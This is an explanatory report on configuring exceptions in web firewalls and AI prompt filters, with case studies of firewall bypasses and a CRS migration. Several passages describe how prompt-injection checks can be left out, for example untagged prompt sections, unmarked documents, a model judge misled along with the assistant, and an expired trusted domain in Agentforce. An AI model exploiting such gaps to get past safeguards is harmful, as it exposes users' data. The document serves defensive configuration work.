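Cisco's entries also apply only to findings by an LLM judge, a language model that gives a second opinion on the text, and the judge is off by default. DefenseClaw's ordinary pattern rules are much more like firewall rules, but for them *Tuning* suggests narrowing the pattern, lowering the rule's severity or removing the rule. The CRS project discourages this kind of editing.

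An operator can also delete text before it reaches the LLM judge. One of Cisco's examples removes words such as "system" and "bot" because the agent software inserts them as labels. The judge then assesses slightly different text from what the model receives. An optional field limits the deletion to one type of judge. If the operator leaves it empty, the deletion applies to every type, including the one that checks for prompt injection.

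### Part of the prompt left unscanned

A prompt often contains more than the user's question, such as the application's instructions, earlier messages or retrieved documents. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how an operator can put tags around parts of the prompt so that Bedrock checks only those parts. AWS suggests not tagging the developer's instructions, search results from trusted sources and conversation history that the filter may have already checked, which also saves time and money.

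For the pharmacy, the narrowest use of tags is to tag the pharmacist's question and leave the hospital's drug reference text, which is full of doses, untagged. This stops false alarms from the reference text but not from the question. Leaving the patient's record untagged too would be much riskier, because the record may contain a letter from outside the hospital, and no filter would check that letter for planted instructions.

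In the two API calls that use tags, Bedrock checks an untagged prompt for harmful content but not for prompt attacks. The prompt-attack filter needs tags because the developer's own instructions can look just like an attack. An application can therefore have this filter set to high without any checks for prompt attacks taking place. Operators can't try selective checking in the web console because AWS offers it only through its software development kit. AWS recommends a new random tag name for every request, so that users can't predict the tag and end the checked section early.

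Azure leaves some text unscanned even when no exception is configured. In its standard chat format, the harm filters and the direct-attack filter scan the latest user message. To have a document checked for hidden attacks, the developer must mark it as a document and turn on the relevant filter, which is off by default. For example, a pharmacy that adds patient records to its prompts must do both to have the records checked. Model Armor scans each prompt without reference to earlier messages, so it can't detect a pattern that becomes suspicious only over several messages.

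### A separate policy for one application

All these settings are safer when they apply to one application rather than the whole organization. Azure attaches a set of filters, which Microsoft now calls a guardrail, to each deployment. Model Armor uses templates for the same purpose, and Google recommends separate templates for prompts and responses because the two carry different risks. Microsoft advises against using a single default for all agents and offers a short questionnaire for choosing controls based on an agent's users, data and tools.

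Azure also lets an application choose the guardrail for each call. The application names a guardrail in a request header, and that guardrail replaces the deployment's for that call only. This allows the narrowest exception for the pharmacy on Azure. The application checks that the user has logged in as a pharmacist, names the relaxed guardrail for that user's questions and leaves everyone else on the normal one. The prompt's wording doesn't affect the choice. But the exception relies on the application to choose correctly, and any other program with access to the deployment could presumably name the relaxed guardrail too.

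A separate policy is usually a complete set of controls, whereas a firewall exclusion only records a difference from the shared rules. On Azure, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If the pharmacy's agent gets its own guardrail just to change one self-harm setting, that guardrail must also contain every other control the hospital wants. If it has no control for the data that tools return, the filter doesn't scan that data, however strict the model's guardrail is. Cisco's documentation describes a neater arrangement for organizations that serve several customers, in which each customer has a separate file of exceptions and all of them share the same rules.

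Large organizations can also set a minimum strictness, which Google calls a floor, for all their applications. Model Armor rejects any new or modified template that is less strict than the floor. However, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project's own floor overrides the one it inherits, and an administrator can disable the inherited floor for the project. The floor therefore prevents template authors from carelessly setting weaker filters, but someone with the right to change the floor can still weaken them.

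In a similar Microsoft system, administrators require certain controls across a subscription and then exempt specific deployments or groups of resources. Microsoft suggests exemptions for test environments and for older deployments that can't meet new requirements. The older deployments may need closer monitoring than most, because they may still be running in five years.

### A policy in plain language

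Finally, the operator can describe the exception in words. NeMo's "self check input" uses a language model to check whether the user's message complies with a policy. Check Point customers can describe what they want to detect, and an AI assistant turns the description into a combination of pattern rules and rules about meaning. DefenseClaw's LLM judge uses a prompt that operators can edit, according to Cisco's *Policies*.

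The pharmacy could write that questions about dangerous doses are acceptable when they concern treating a patient. No other mechanism expresses what the hospital wants as directly. Unlike an allowlist, the model can also allow for drugs and phrasings that nobody anticipated.

The exception's scope depends on how the model interprets the sentence. It might accept any dose question that mentions a patient, which anyone can do. A written policy can limit these questions to pharmacists, but the model can't distinguish a pharmacist from someone who claims to be one unless the application supplies the user's role separately. NeMo's check has a further weakness because NVIDIA uses the application's main model for it, so a prompt that misleads the model as judge might also mislead it as assistant. Operators of Check Point's product should also test the compiled policy, because that is what runs and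 it may not match the description.

### Rules, scores and fields

A firewall exclusion can be precise because the rules are numbered and the fields are named before any request arrives. Some AI filters provide part of this structure.

DefenseClaw's default pack has 128 pattern rules, each with its own identifier, severity and confidence, according to Cisco. Bedrock's classifier scores six categories separately. In an example from AWS, it rates one statement as hateful with high confidence, violent with medium confidence and insulting with low confidence. Separate scores are better than a single one, but a category covers far more than a firewall rule does, and operators cannot exclude dose questions from it.

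Exceptions for specific fields are easier to restore than exceptions for specific rules. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, the manual for an add-on to a gateway between applications and models, describes a setting that selects which part of a structured request to check. If the pharmacy's software sends the question and the drug reference text as separate fields, the operator can set the filter to check only the question. Like Bedrock's tags, though, this setting determines whether the filter checks a piece of text, not which checks it runs.

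An operator who wants exceptions that depend on both the category and the source of the text has to build them. AWS lets programs call its filter without calling a model, so a pharmacy's software could submit the pharmacist's question with a relaxed policy for dangerous content, and the patient's record with a strict check for prompt attacks. This would resemble the firewall's grid, with categories in place of rules. It needs more code and an extra call for each part, and someone has to update it when developers add a new source of text.

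Extra code can't solve the remaining problem, which is that the filter has to find the reason for an exception in the same text it is judging. When WordPress saves a blog post, the firewall can use the page address and field name to recognize that HTML is normal there, whatever the post contains. A filter that makes allowances for medical text has only the text itself to show that it is medical, and an attacker can write medical-sounding text. An exception based on a login, a deployment or a separate field is therefore more reliable than one based on the subject. Cloudflare's rule for bank staff has this advantage because it depends on the user's network rather than on any claim in the prompt.

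The effect of the exception may also change after the operator has tested it. Check Point updates its detectors daily to deal with new attacks and reduce false positives, so the same threshold may let through different text next month, and the false positive that justified the exception may have gone. Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* describes a choice of filter version, which should allow an operator to test a new version before switching to it.

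### Trial runs, expiry dates and review

Log-only mode has carried over well from firewalls. Four of the six vendors document it, under four different names.

| Filter | Name | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Annotate | Needs approval for the four harm categories; not available for agents |
| Bedrock | Detect | The application must record the results if it wants to study them |
| Model Armor | Inspect only | Of no use unless the operator turns on logging |
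| DefenseClaw | Observe | The operator must later switch to "action" to block anything |

Google advises starting in a mode that logs without blocking, and turning on blocking only after studying the logs. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends such a mode for comparing settings without affecting customers. For a single new rule, Cisco suggests lowering the severity so that the rule can't block anything, then restoring it after a week.

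These modes are also useful after an exception is in place. When a firewall operator excludes a rule for a field, the rule no longer checks that field, so there is no record of what it would have found. Azure, by contrast, can keep returning verdicts for filters and severity levels that no longer block, according to Microsoft. If the pharmacy raises its self-harm threshold to high, it can still count the prompts graded medium and read a sample of them. A sudden increase, or a group of prompts unrelated to patients, would show that someone was using the exception for another purpose.

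Expiry dates are much rarer. *Policies* shows a DefenseClaw exception with an end date and a reason, and says that the log still records each finding the exception suppresses. The format in *Suppressions* also includes a reason but has no field for an end date. Operators therefore need to check which format their installed version accepts before relying on an exception to expire. Microsoft's instructions for exempting a deployment from a company-wide policy mention neither a reason nor an end date.

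Cisco is stricter than most about giving reasons for exceptions. *Tune PII false positives*, its page on personal data, tells operators to always give a reason because "Future-you will not remember why", although one of the page's four sample exceptions has none. The page also tells operators never to suppress a whole family of rules. It recommends suppressing at most 20% of any rule's findings and rewriting the rule if the share is higher. The 20% limit is useful as a warning sign but hard to meet. In the invented service with a million prompts a day, 92% of the alarms were false, and at that rate operators would have to rewrite many rules or put up with many false alarms.

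Microsoft provides a page for reviewing exceptions that compares the guardrails of all deployments and can sort them by which filters are off. It also lists deployments that violate company policy. Speakeasy, a smaller vendor, goes further by listing individual exceptions. Its *Exclusion Rules* describes a table with the scope, status and creation date of each exception, and deleting an entry restores the findings it suppressed. The product also includes a read-only library of ready-made exceptions for harmless values such as published test card numbers, much like the CRS project's exclusion packages for WordPress.

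Speakeasy hides the excluded values in its audit logs because they are often sensitive. This avoids the firewall's problem of passwords in log files, but a reviewer may see who added an exception and when without seeing exactly what it lets through.

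## Case reports: exceptions that switched off more than intended

Two firewall exceptions turned out to be security flaws because they left far more unchecked than intended. One was in the Core Rule Set's exclusion package for Drupal, and the other was in Cloudflare's handling of website certificates. In both cases, the people responsible published an account of what went wrong.

### A Drupal exclusion on sites without Drupal

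In June 2021, Andrew Howe of Loadbalancer.org was examining CRS 3 before his company built it into its products. He noticed that part of the Drupal package was active on every standard installation, even if the operator had never enabled it (Howe, 2021, *Announcing CVE-2021-35368*). That part could stop the firewall from inspecting the body of a request, where a browser puts form entries and uploaded files. CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, lists the fault as CVE-2021-35368.

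Folini, who wrote the faulty rules, explained them in the OWASP CRS advisory. CRS 3 loaded all its exclusion packages, then skipped those the operator hadn't enabled. ModSecurity runs its request rules in two phases, so each package needed a skip for each phase. The Drupal package had no skip for the first phase. By itself, this would have done little harm. Folini guesses that running the unneeded rules slowed the firewall by 3 or 4%.

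But three of those rules turned off body inspection completely. They were meant for a few kinds of file upload in Drupal, and a comment in the code referred to "extensive checks" that the uploads were legitimate. The checks tested only part of the request's address, because many sites install Drupal in a folder whose name can't be predicted. Some applications also ignore part of the address, and a firewall in front of them can't determine which part. An outsider could therefore send a request that the firewall treated as a Drupal upload but the application treated as something else. The application would then process a body that the firewall hadn't inspected.

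If the skip had worked, only sites that had enabled the Drupal package would have been exposed. An always-active package would have mattered much less if the three rules had excluded a few checks instead of all of them. Together, the two mistakes affected every CRS 3 installation that included the packages. Many commercial products leave the packages out, so their customers were not affected.

INCIBE's *CVE-2021-35368*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. OWASP CRS rated it 8.0 or higher and added that the right score depends on the application, since an attacker who gets past the firewall still needs a weakness to exploit.

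According to The Daily Swig's *Lessons learned*, the fault had existed for at least four years. A day after publishing the advisory, Folini added the old 3.0 releases to the list of affected versions, but INCIBE's entry still starts at 3.1.0. Anyone running 3.0 who checked only that entry would wrongly conclude their site was safe. The project no longer supported 3.0 and told anyone still using it to delete the Drupal file or replace it with the corrected one.

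The maintainers confirmed the fault on the day Howe wrote to them and released corrected versions 20 days later. They had first tried to find out what the three rules were for. After hours of clicking around in Drupal, they couldn't produce a request that met the rules' conditions, and they suspected that the original false positives had come from some rare add-on modules. Nobody could remember why the rules turned off the whole inspection when the other packages were more cautious. So they deleted all three, added the missing skip and warned Drupal users that false positives might return. If someone had recorded the original problem, they might have been able to write a narrower exclusion instead.

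### A certificate check that let other requests through

A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site. In one common method, the authority gives the applicant a unique piece of text, called a token, and then requests it from an agreed address on the site. If Cloudflare manages the certificate, it answers that request itself.

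Some firewall features can interfere with the check and make certificate renewals fail. *How we mitigated a vulnerability in Cloudflare's ACME validation logic* (Deshpande, Mitchell and Garofalo, 2026) explains that Cloudflare therefore turned those features off whenever a request carried a token from a certificate order in progress. This looked safe because Cloudflare would answer the request itself, so the customer's server would never receive it.

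The code checked that the token was active but not that it belonged to the website in the request. If the token belonged to another site, Cloudflare might have no response to return. In that case, it forwarded the request to the customer's server with the firewall features still off.

Researchers at the security company FearsOff reported the fault through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme on October 13, 2025. Cloudflare fixed it on October 27, according to *ACME flaw in Cloudflare allowed attackers to reach origin servers* (Paganini, 2026). Cloudflare published its account on January 19, 2026, but did not say how long the fault had existed.

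Cloudflare now turns the features off only if the token is valid for the website in the request, in which case Cloudflare has an answer to send back. This fix is better than deleting the exception because certificate renewals still work. Cloudflare could make it because its engineers, unlike the CRS maintainers, knew exactly which requests the exception was for.

Customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix, but they couldn't have prevented the problem, because the exception was in Cloudflare's own code. Reviewing every exclusion in their own settings would not have revealed it. Customers of a hosted AI filter are in the same position if the vendor has built exceptions into it.

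### What the exceptions relied on

Both exceptions depended on something the sender controls. Drupal's relied on the address of the request, which anyone can type. Cloudflare's relied on a token that the certificate authority issues and outsiders can't easily guess. But a valid token showed only that some website had a certificate order in progress, and the exception should have required proof about one particular website. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it relaxed its prompt filter for everyone with a valid staff login when only pharmacists needed the exception.

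Each exception was also much wider than the problem behind it. A few rules had presumably matched some Drupal uploads, but the exception turned off every rule for every field in the request body, which is wider than any exclusion in the manual's grid. Cloudflare turned off firewall features because they might interfere with one exchange with a certificate authority. This was harmless when Cloudflare answered the request itself, but the features also stayed off when the request went on to a customer's server.

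Both exceptions switched off more than intended because two systems interpreted the same request differently. In the Drupal case, the firewall and the application matched the request to different pages, which Folini calls a typical firewall problem. In the Cloudflare case, the exception treated the request as a certificate check that would end at Cloudflare, but the customer's server received it as an ordinary request. More careful address matching would have helped with Drupal but not at Cloudflare, where the match was exact and the mistake was assuming the request would go no further.

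An outsider can also gain control of something that was trustworthy when the operator wrote the exception. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes a 2025 case in which Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce, still listed an expired web domain as a trusted destination. An attacker could have bought the domain cheaply and used it to collect customer data.

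### Why published packages make gaps predictable

Developers of exclusion packages have to write conditions for sites they have never seen, which is why the Drupal rules accepted any folder. An operator who writes an exclusion for one site knows where the application is and can name the full address.

A package also puts the same gaps on every site that uses it, and anyone can read its files. An attacker who knows that a site runs WordPress behind the CRS with the matching package can look up which rules skip which fields, then experiment on a private copy without setting off alarms at the real site. An operator's handwritten exclusions reveal much less, but they may contain worse mistakes that nobody outside the company will notice.

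Public files help defenders too. Howe says he found the Drupal fault only because he was free to read the source, unlike with proprietary products, which customers have to trust blindly. But the files had been public for years before anyone reported the problem, and outsiders found Cloudflare's problem even though its code was private. In the Drupal case, it seems that nobody had the job of reading the packages.

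The CRS project had hoped that the communities around Drupal, WordPress and other applications would take on some of this work, but very few did. By 2021, the project was struggling to maintain the packages, especially those for software that none of its developers used, and it wasn't reviewing them regularly.

Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, needs some unusual HTTP methods, which are the commands in a web request, such as reading, moving or deleting a file. In *Nextcloud and the Modsecurity Core Rule Set*, a user on its support forum complains that people had learned by trial and error which pages needed these methods. So many address patterns accumulated that the exclusions generally allowed 17 additional methods, which the user considers close to disabling the check. The user wanted help from Nextcloud's developers, who know which pages need which methods. This is one person's opinion,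 but the process is easy to believe, because adding a pattern stops a complaint and removing one might cause another.

### One missed attack or a rule set bypass

The CRS project considers a fault like the Drupal one much more serious than an attack its rules fail to recognize. It uses the term "rule set bypass" for input that switches off the firewall's checks, so that an attack in the same request goes unnoticed. A bypass is partial if it disables only some rules or works only for some kinds of request.

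In OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program*, Folini calls individual missed attacks more or less daily business. If someone finds a SQL injection that gets through, the maintainers improve a rule and move on. After a rule set bypass, the firewall no longer applies that rule, so improving it doesn't help, and even attacks that the CRS has recognized for years get through.

The Drupal fault was a partial bypass by this definition because it affected only the request body, although The Daily Swig called it complete. The same distinction helps operators write exclusions. An exclusion limited to one rule and one field can let some attacks through, but one that stops inspection altogether becomes a rule set bypass once outsiders can meet its condition.

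The project learned how common such faults were in spring 2022, when Yahoo paid for a three-week bug bounty on the CRS. An earlier attempt had produced no reports, but that was weak evidence that the rules were secure. One bounty hunter had asked Folini why he would share a way past a firewall. For the second attempt, the bug bounty company Intigriti invited specialists who had published firewall bypasses. They sent 175 reports containing 511 separate payloads, or pieces of attack text. The maintainers had planned for about two findings a week, so the reports amounted to more than a year and a half of work.

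The reports included almost a dozen partial rule set bypasses and no complete one. Folini does not say how many involved exclusions. Some of the faults were in ModSecurity, so exclusion packages can't explain all of them. The two projects had fixed all the partial bypasses by September 2022. In February 2023, the CRS team finished fixing the remaining findings, except for five payloads it decided not to address and two findings that depended on ModSecurity or the web server. Many Linux distributions were slow to ship the fixes to their users.

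The maintainers found it hard to recognize a partial bypass. Several reports that had looked innocent turned out to be critical. They had also closed reports on the assumption that the payloads within each one were closely related. In October 2022, they spent half of a week-long retreat reducing 40 open tests to a handful. Then they ran the tests for all the payloads and found about 50 that the rules still missed. Each payload now has its own identifier and test. Anyone narrowing an exception can likewise replay every relevant input, including those from problems that seemed solved.

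Later faults show that a site with no exclusions can have the same problem. OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.8.0 and 3.3.7 released* (2024) describes a partial bypass of body inspection that affected default installations on some platforms. The standard list of permitted content types, the labels that identify a body's format, caused the bypass. In 2026, OWASP CRS fixed five more vulnerabilities in two rounds of releases. Two of the five vulnerabilities had affected every earlier version of the rule set.

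### From packages to plugins

After the Drupal fault, the CRS team met and agreed on four reforms, which Folini described to The Daily Swig. Exclusion packages would become optional plugins. The project would forbid certain powerful directives, such as the one that had turned off body inspection. Reviewers would get a formal checklist for every rule, especially new ones. The project would also start a bug bounty if it could find sponsors.

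The ban on powerful directives is the only one of the four that limits the damage once a mistake has got through. With it, a package with a badly written condition could still remove too many checks, but it couldn't turn off body inspection entirely. However, some false positives would then need several narrow exclusions instead of one broad one.

Plugins address the other half of the Drupal fault. In CRS 3, an inactive package was still on the server and stayed inactive only if the skips worked. A missing skip can't activate a plugin whose files are not on the server. OWASP CRS's *Plugins*, the manual page on the new system, gives security as a prime reason for the change, since fewer installed rules mean fewer chances of a bug. The page misidentifies the Drupal fault as CVE-2021-41773, which is a flaw in the Apache web server.

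OWASP CRS's *The CRS Plugin Mechanism* (2022) introduced the plugin system in January 2022, but the packages stayed in the standard download until CRS 4. OWASP CRS's *Let CRS 4 be your valentine!* (2024) announced that version in February 2024, more than two and a half years after Howe's report. Folini says that dealing with the bug bounty's findings delayed CRS 4 by a year.

Operators now have to install the exclusion plugins they need. An owner who upgrades a WordPress site from CRS 3 and forgets the plugin loses all the exclusions in the old package, and OWASP CRS warns about this in its upgrade instructions. This may block many bloggers, but the owner will soon hear about it. Under the old arrangement, sites without Drupal had exclusions they didn't need, and no complaints revealed them.

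Some exceptions remain in the standard rule set. OWASP CRS's *What's In The Rules* lists a file of common ones that let certain legitimate traffic, including the Apache web server's connections to itself, pass without inspection. Every installation needs to handle this traffic, so there is a reasonable case for including the file, but every installation would then share any mistake in it.

A plugin can still apply too broadly if one firewall protects several applications. The WordPress plugin applies to requests for all of them unless the operator limits it. The manual recommends enabling each exclusion plugin only for its own application, which reduces the scope of any bypass it might contain. With ModSecurity, the operator gives each site a label in the server's configuration, and a rule turns the plugin off wherever the label doesn't match.

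Coraza, another engine that runs the CRS, did not support those labels as of the manual's last note on the matter, in 2024. The manual suggests testing the Host header instead, which names the website the browser wants. The sender writes this header, as with the address in the Drupal case, but servers normally use it to decide which site gets the request, so a false name would usually just send the request to WordPress. The condition is sound as long as the firewall and the server both use the name in that header.

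### Quality tiers and longer lists

The project keeps a public registry that marks each plugin as tested, in testing or draft. A tested plugin has gone through the same review as the core rules, while a draft may be incomplete or change in ways that break a site. The labels show how thoroughly someone has checked a plugin but not how much it switches off, so a tested plugin may still be too broad for a particular site.

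The registry also lists plugins by outside authors. OWASP CRS's *Writing Plugins* says the project can't guarantee their quality and advises operators to examine them before using them in production. The upgrade instructions name four third-party exclusion plugins for applications such as the webmail program Roundcube, all maintained by the same person. The maintainer may know these applications much better than the CRS team does, but if he or she loses interest, all four sets of exclusions will go out of date at once.

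OWASP CRS 4.31.0, released on November 23, 2026, makes narrower plugins possible. Until this version, a plugin that added to the CRS's list of permitted HTTP methods, for example to support Nextcloud, had to copy the whole list. If the maintainers later removed a risky method from the original, a plugin with an old copy could presumably still have allowed it. Plugins can now extend the original list with only the methods they add.

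The release also changes the format of the lists. Operators who have set their own permitted methods or HTTP versions, or who use the plugins for Nextcloud, SOGo or Plausible, need to read the instructions before upgrading. The release doesn't settle which pages should accept the additional methods, which was the forum user's main complaint.

### Has anyone exploited such gaps?

Neither the CRS maintainers nor Cloudflare knew of anyone using these faults maliciously. The two cases therefore show that sites were exposed, not that they suffered losses.

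For the Drupal fault, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none. Folini listed signs of an attack for operators to look for in their logs and asked them to report anything they found. But few sites are likely to have kept four years of logs, and the firewall wouldn't have raised an alert about a request body it hadn't inspected. Cloudflare was better placed to search because its customers' traffic passes through its own network. It reports that it found no evidence of abuse but doesn't describe how it looked.

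Well-sourced accounts of a break-in through any firewall exclusion or allowlist are hard to find, but there is much better evidence that people try to benefit from allowances for search engines and other automated visitors. Search engines collect pages with programs called crawlers, and many website owners accept any request that names a well-known crawler because they want their pages indexed. Folini's *Introducing the Fake Bot Plugin* (OWASP CRS, 2022) describes a plugin that checks whether such a request comes from the company it names. In a little over two weeks on a server that was "not overly popular", the plugin caught 112 requests from 29 addresses. The log doesn't record why they were sent, and some may have been harmless.

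HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers far more traffic. The company, which sells protection against fake crawlers, examined two weeks of requests that claimed to come from 16 well-known AI crawlers and similar tools, and found that 5.7% were false, or more than 2 million a day. About one in six requests claiming to come from the tool that fetches pages for ChatGPT users were false. Most of the impostors were copying content in bulk, such as property listings and company earnings reports. HUMAN Security advises website owners to check the sender's network address against the exact addresses that the crawler's operator publishes, and to keep that list up to date.

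A request can be malicious even when its sender is correctly identified. F5's *Abusing Googlebot Services to Deliver Crypto Mining Malware* reports that in 2018 some requests from a malware campaign came from genuine servers of Google's search crawler, which many security vendors allowlist. F5, which sells firewalls, recorded the requests on its own monitoring system and doesn't show that they got past anyone's firewall.

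The Fake Bot plugin would presumably have accepted those requests as genuine, but the CRS would still have inspected them. The plugin adds points to the anomaly score if the claimed identity is false and removes no checks if it is true. An operator who uses it gives up the convenience of exempting search engines from inspection, and may have to write exclusions for any false positives their requests cause.

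## Records from running firewalls: false alarms, accumulated exclusions and clean-up

Even sound exclusions can cause trouble as they accumulate. A large site can collect hundreds over the years, until nobody knows which ones it still needs. In 2026, Franziska Bühler described cleaning up such a collection while moving a customer of her employer, netnea, from CRS 3 to CRS 4. Netnea sells tools for tuning the CRS.

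### What the broad exclusions were hiding

The customer is a large company with many websites and applications and millions of requests a day. It had run CRS 3 for several years at paranoia level 3, which the manual suggests for online banking, with the recommended threshold of 5. These settings are strict, but the company also had several hundred exclusions. Some removed a rule completely, and others removed every rule with a given tag, such as all the rules against SQL injection.

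Exclusions this wide prevent the log entries that would show whether anyone still needs them. OWASP CRS explains that the engine never executes a rule that a start-up exclusion has removed, so the rule logs nothing. Suppose a search field once set off false alarms, and an administrator turned off all the SQL injection rules to stop them. The log will look the same if developers later remove the field or if someone attacks a different one. A narrow exclusion has this problem too, but only for one rule and one field.

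Bühler kept the narrow exclusions and removed the broad ones, revealing traffic that the firewall had not been logging. The site needed only a small part of many of the broad exclusions, such as one rule switched off for a single field or cookie. Bühler doesn't say how many exclusions the company had before and after, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Two rule sets on the same traffic

The simplest way to find out whether a site needs an exclusion is to delete it and watch for false alarms. On a firewall that blocks at a score of 5, this may block customers. Raising the threshold first would avoid that, but netnea considers a higher threshold unacceptable in production. Bühler therefore wrote a plugin that runs CRS 3 and CRS 4 side by side in the same firewall.

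CRS 3 and CRS 4 use overlapping rule numbers, so the operator first puts an 8 in front of every CRS 4 number. As netnea explains, the plugin then removes the CRS 4 rules that do the blocking. Each request goes through CRS 4, which only logs what it finds, and then through CRS 3, which can still block it.

The old exclusions nearly spoiled this trial. After the renumbering, an exclusion by rule number affects only CRS 3, but an exclusion for the tag `attack-sqli` affects every rule with that tag, including the new ones. The tag exclusions would therefore have kept the same traffic out of both the old and new logs. Bühler solved this by renaming the tags in CRS 4, for example to `attack-sqli_crs4`.

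Anyone who copies this should test it with start-up exclusions, which treat the tag as a search pattern. An exclusion for `attack-sqli` would presumably still match the longer name, so a new name that doesn't contain the old one would be safer.

The upgrade check that OWASP CRS recommends misses exclusions made by tag. *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 5 rule changes* (2026) tells operators to extract the number of every rule their exclusions mention, then look up whether CRS 4 has removed, renumbered or split it. An exclusion for a renumbered rule does nothing, so the false alarm returns and somebody notices. An exclusion by tag contains no rule number, so the suggested command doesn't list it. It keeps working after the upgrade and switches off any new rules with the same tag. Operators need to search separately for these exclusions, which are the ones that most need review.

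### False alarms on "La France"

Bühler hadn't expected so many new false positives. C-Rex Fangs, the program netnea uses to find them in the logs, couldn't handle that many, so she had to make it faster. One new rule, which looks for Unix commands, flagged harmless requests that contained "La France" or "Route des Alpes" because "La" and "Route" are also the names of commands.

The CRS maintainers address this problem in their archived checklist at OWASP. They give the example of `sh`, a short command name that also appears in ordinary text, and suggest that the rule look for `/bin/sh` instead. A correction like this helps every site at once, whereas each operator has to write exclusions separately.

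Anyone can see that "La France" is harmless, but Bühler had to ask the people responsible for the application about many other requests. A request that contains part of a database command might come from an intruder or from a reporting tool that the accounts department uses every month, and a firewall specialist can't tell which from the log. Tuning only on traffic from logged-in users would avoid some of these questions, but O'Reilly's *How to tune your WAF installation to reduce false positives* cautions that trusting such users might be naive, depending on the size of the business. Such trust is probably naive for a company with millions of requests a day.

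The company's developers attended the kickoff meeting because Bühler knew she would need their help. netnea normally recommends that the operator move a site to CRS 4 one part at a time. Lack of application knowledge also ruled out this approach, because with so many applications, working out which pages were ready would have taken too long.

### From 10% to 100%

Instead, at the end of March 2026, Bühler began using the plugin to send a random 10% of requests through CRS 4 in blocking mode and the rest through CRS 3. She raised the share to 30%, 50%, 75% and, at the end of May, 100%.

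The plugin uses each request's identifier to calculate a number from 0 to 99, and applies CRS 4 if the number is below the chosen percentage. It makes this choice for each request, not for each visitor, so at 10%, a harmless form that CRS 4 would block will fail about one time in ten and will probably go through if the user tries again. This limits the damage but makes the fault hard to reproduce, and some users won't report an error that disappears.

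Soon after sampling started, Fangs stopped showing the CRS 4 false positives, although they were still happening. CRS 4 stores some of its scores under different names, so the log that Fangs reads contained only zeros. Bühler went back to parallel mode, added a rule that copies the scores to the old names, and resumed sampling. An operator who watched only the number of false alarms could easily have concluded that the tuning was finished.

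With the rollout at 30% of traffic, she updated the rules from version 4.22.0 to 4.25.0. Earlier updates had caused no trouble, but this one brought new and changed rules that blocked legitimate users. The damage was small because it affected one field in each of two applications and only 30% of their traffic. If she did the project again, she would install such an update while CRS 4 was still only logging.

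Version 4.25 should need less attention from now on because it is a long-term support release. OWASP CRS says its quarterly updates will contain no new rules, so they won't invalidate exclusions. But they may still block requests that used to get through. In April, for example, the project planned for the first update to reject an obsolete version of HTTP that some old monitoring programs may still use. The project advises operators to read each update's release notes and to review an exclusion if a security fix changes the rule it refers to.

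### Seven months

| Phase | Time | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Project set-up and plugin deployment | Late October to mid-December 2025 | 22% |
| Tuning in parallel mode | Mid-December to late March | 44% |
| Sampling | Late March to late May | 28% |
| Final clean-up | After the switch | 6% (expected) |

Bühler removed the broad exclusions in the first two weeks. The tuning, which included working out what the site needed in their place, took much longer. Parallel mode lasted about 14 weeks, although OWASP CRS suggests one or two weeks for a trial. A small site at paranoia level 1 should need far less time, but this company had hundreds of exclusions and a strict paranoia level, and Bühler says they always took more time rather than risk disruption.

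Readers can't turn the percentages into a budget because she doesn't give the number of hours. The 44% also includes her work on Fangs, which another operator wouldn't have to repeat.

In the final clean-up, the operator removes CRS 3, its exclusions and the plugin, then gives the CRS 4 rules their normal numbers back. The new exclusions still contain the temporary numbers, so they need the same change. Otherwise the exclusions stop working and the false alarms return.

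Bühler says the company now has better security and a minimal set of exclusions. That is plausible, since CRS 4 has more rules and fewer of them are switched off. But she concentrated on false positives and admits that she rarely looked at the log where real attacks would have appeared, so we can't tell from her account whether the firewall stops more attacks than before. She also wrote the plugin, and her employer sells the other tools she used, so she and her employer both benefit from a success story. Her account is more credible because she is willing to describe what went wrong.

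### How many sites are like this one?

Bühler's consulting account of one customer explains how broad exclusions can survive for years, but not how many sites have them. Reliable figures on unreviewed exclusions and on firewalls that only log are hard to find. Vendors sometimes make sweeping claims instead. Wallarm, a security vendor, asserts in *Testing ModSecurity for false positives by books texts* that false positives keep everyone from using paranoia level 2 or higher, but Bühler's customer ran at level 3 for years.

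Folini's old count of exclusions for CRS 2, which netnea published, is the closest thing to a survey. While the project was developing the paranoia levels, he searched the configurations of more than 100 services, including business software, webmail and wikis, for exclusions that he and other administrators had written.

| False positives | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| None or hardly any | 184 |
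| Few | 40 |
| Frequent | 18 |
| Very frequent | 11 |

At least half of the services had exclusions for each of the 11 rules in the last group. These rules and the 18 above them make up only 11% of the 253 rules. If half of all sites have to switch off the same rule, the rule itself needs attention. When Folini published his figures, 12 of the 29 rules had already been removed from the development version of CRS 3, though he planned to bring some of them back at the stricter levels.

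Folini calls the exercise "no hard science". About a dozen administrators had written the exclusions in different styles, and they had tuned some services much more closely than others. The count also can't show how many of the exclusions were still necessary. In Bühler's case, many of the broad exclusions were unnecessary, at least in that form.

### False alarms on newspaper sentences

The CRS project can now measure false positives without waiting for operators to write exclusions. Its testing program, *go-ftw*, sends ordinary sentences through the firewall and counts every match as a false positive. By default, the sentences come from a public collection of news articles.

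In the documentation's example, 10,000 English sentences produced 408 matches at PL 1. Two rules accounted for 198 each, and seven other rules shared the remaining 12. The top two rules probably matched the same sentences. If so, at most 210 sentences matched any rule, which is 2.1% instead of the 4.08% that the program prints. The same test on 10,000 German sentences gave only 44 matches, 38 of them from the same two rules, so a rule set that produces few matches in one language may produce many more in another.

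The number of false alarms also depends on the engine that runs the rules. In a bug report by RedXanadu, *quantitative* (2024), one SQL injection rule matched 31 of 100,000 English news sentences on ModSecurity and 16 on Coraza. In a smaller test, both engines wrongly flagged this sentence as an attack: "People having immunotherapy or other continuing antibody treatments for cancer." Because the counts differ, an operator who switches engines can't assume that the old exclusions are still the right ones.

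These rates, 0.031% and 0.016%, are low, but news sentences are a poor guide to any particular site. According to the *go-ftw* documentation, a rule with few false positives on general text can still produce many on a website that contains program code. Operators can replace the news sentences with text from their own site. A French travel company that did this would probably have found the "La France" problem before its customers did.

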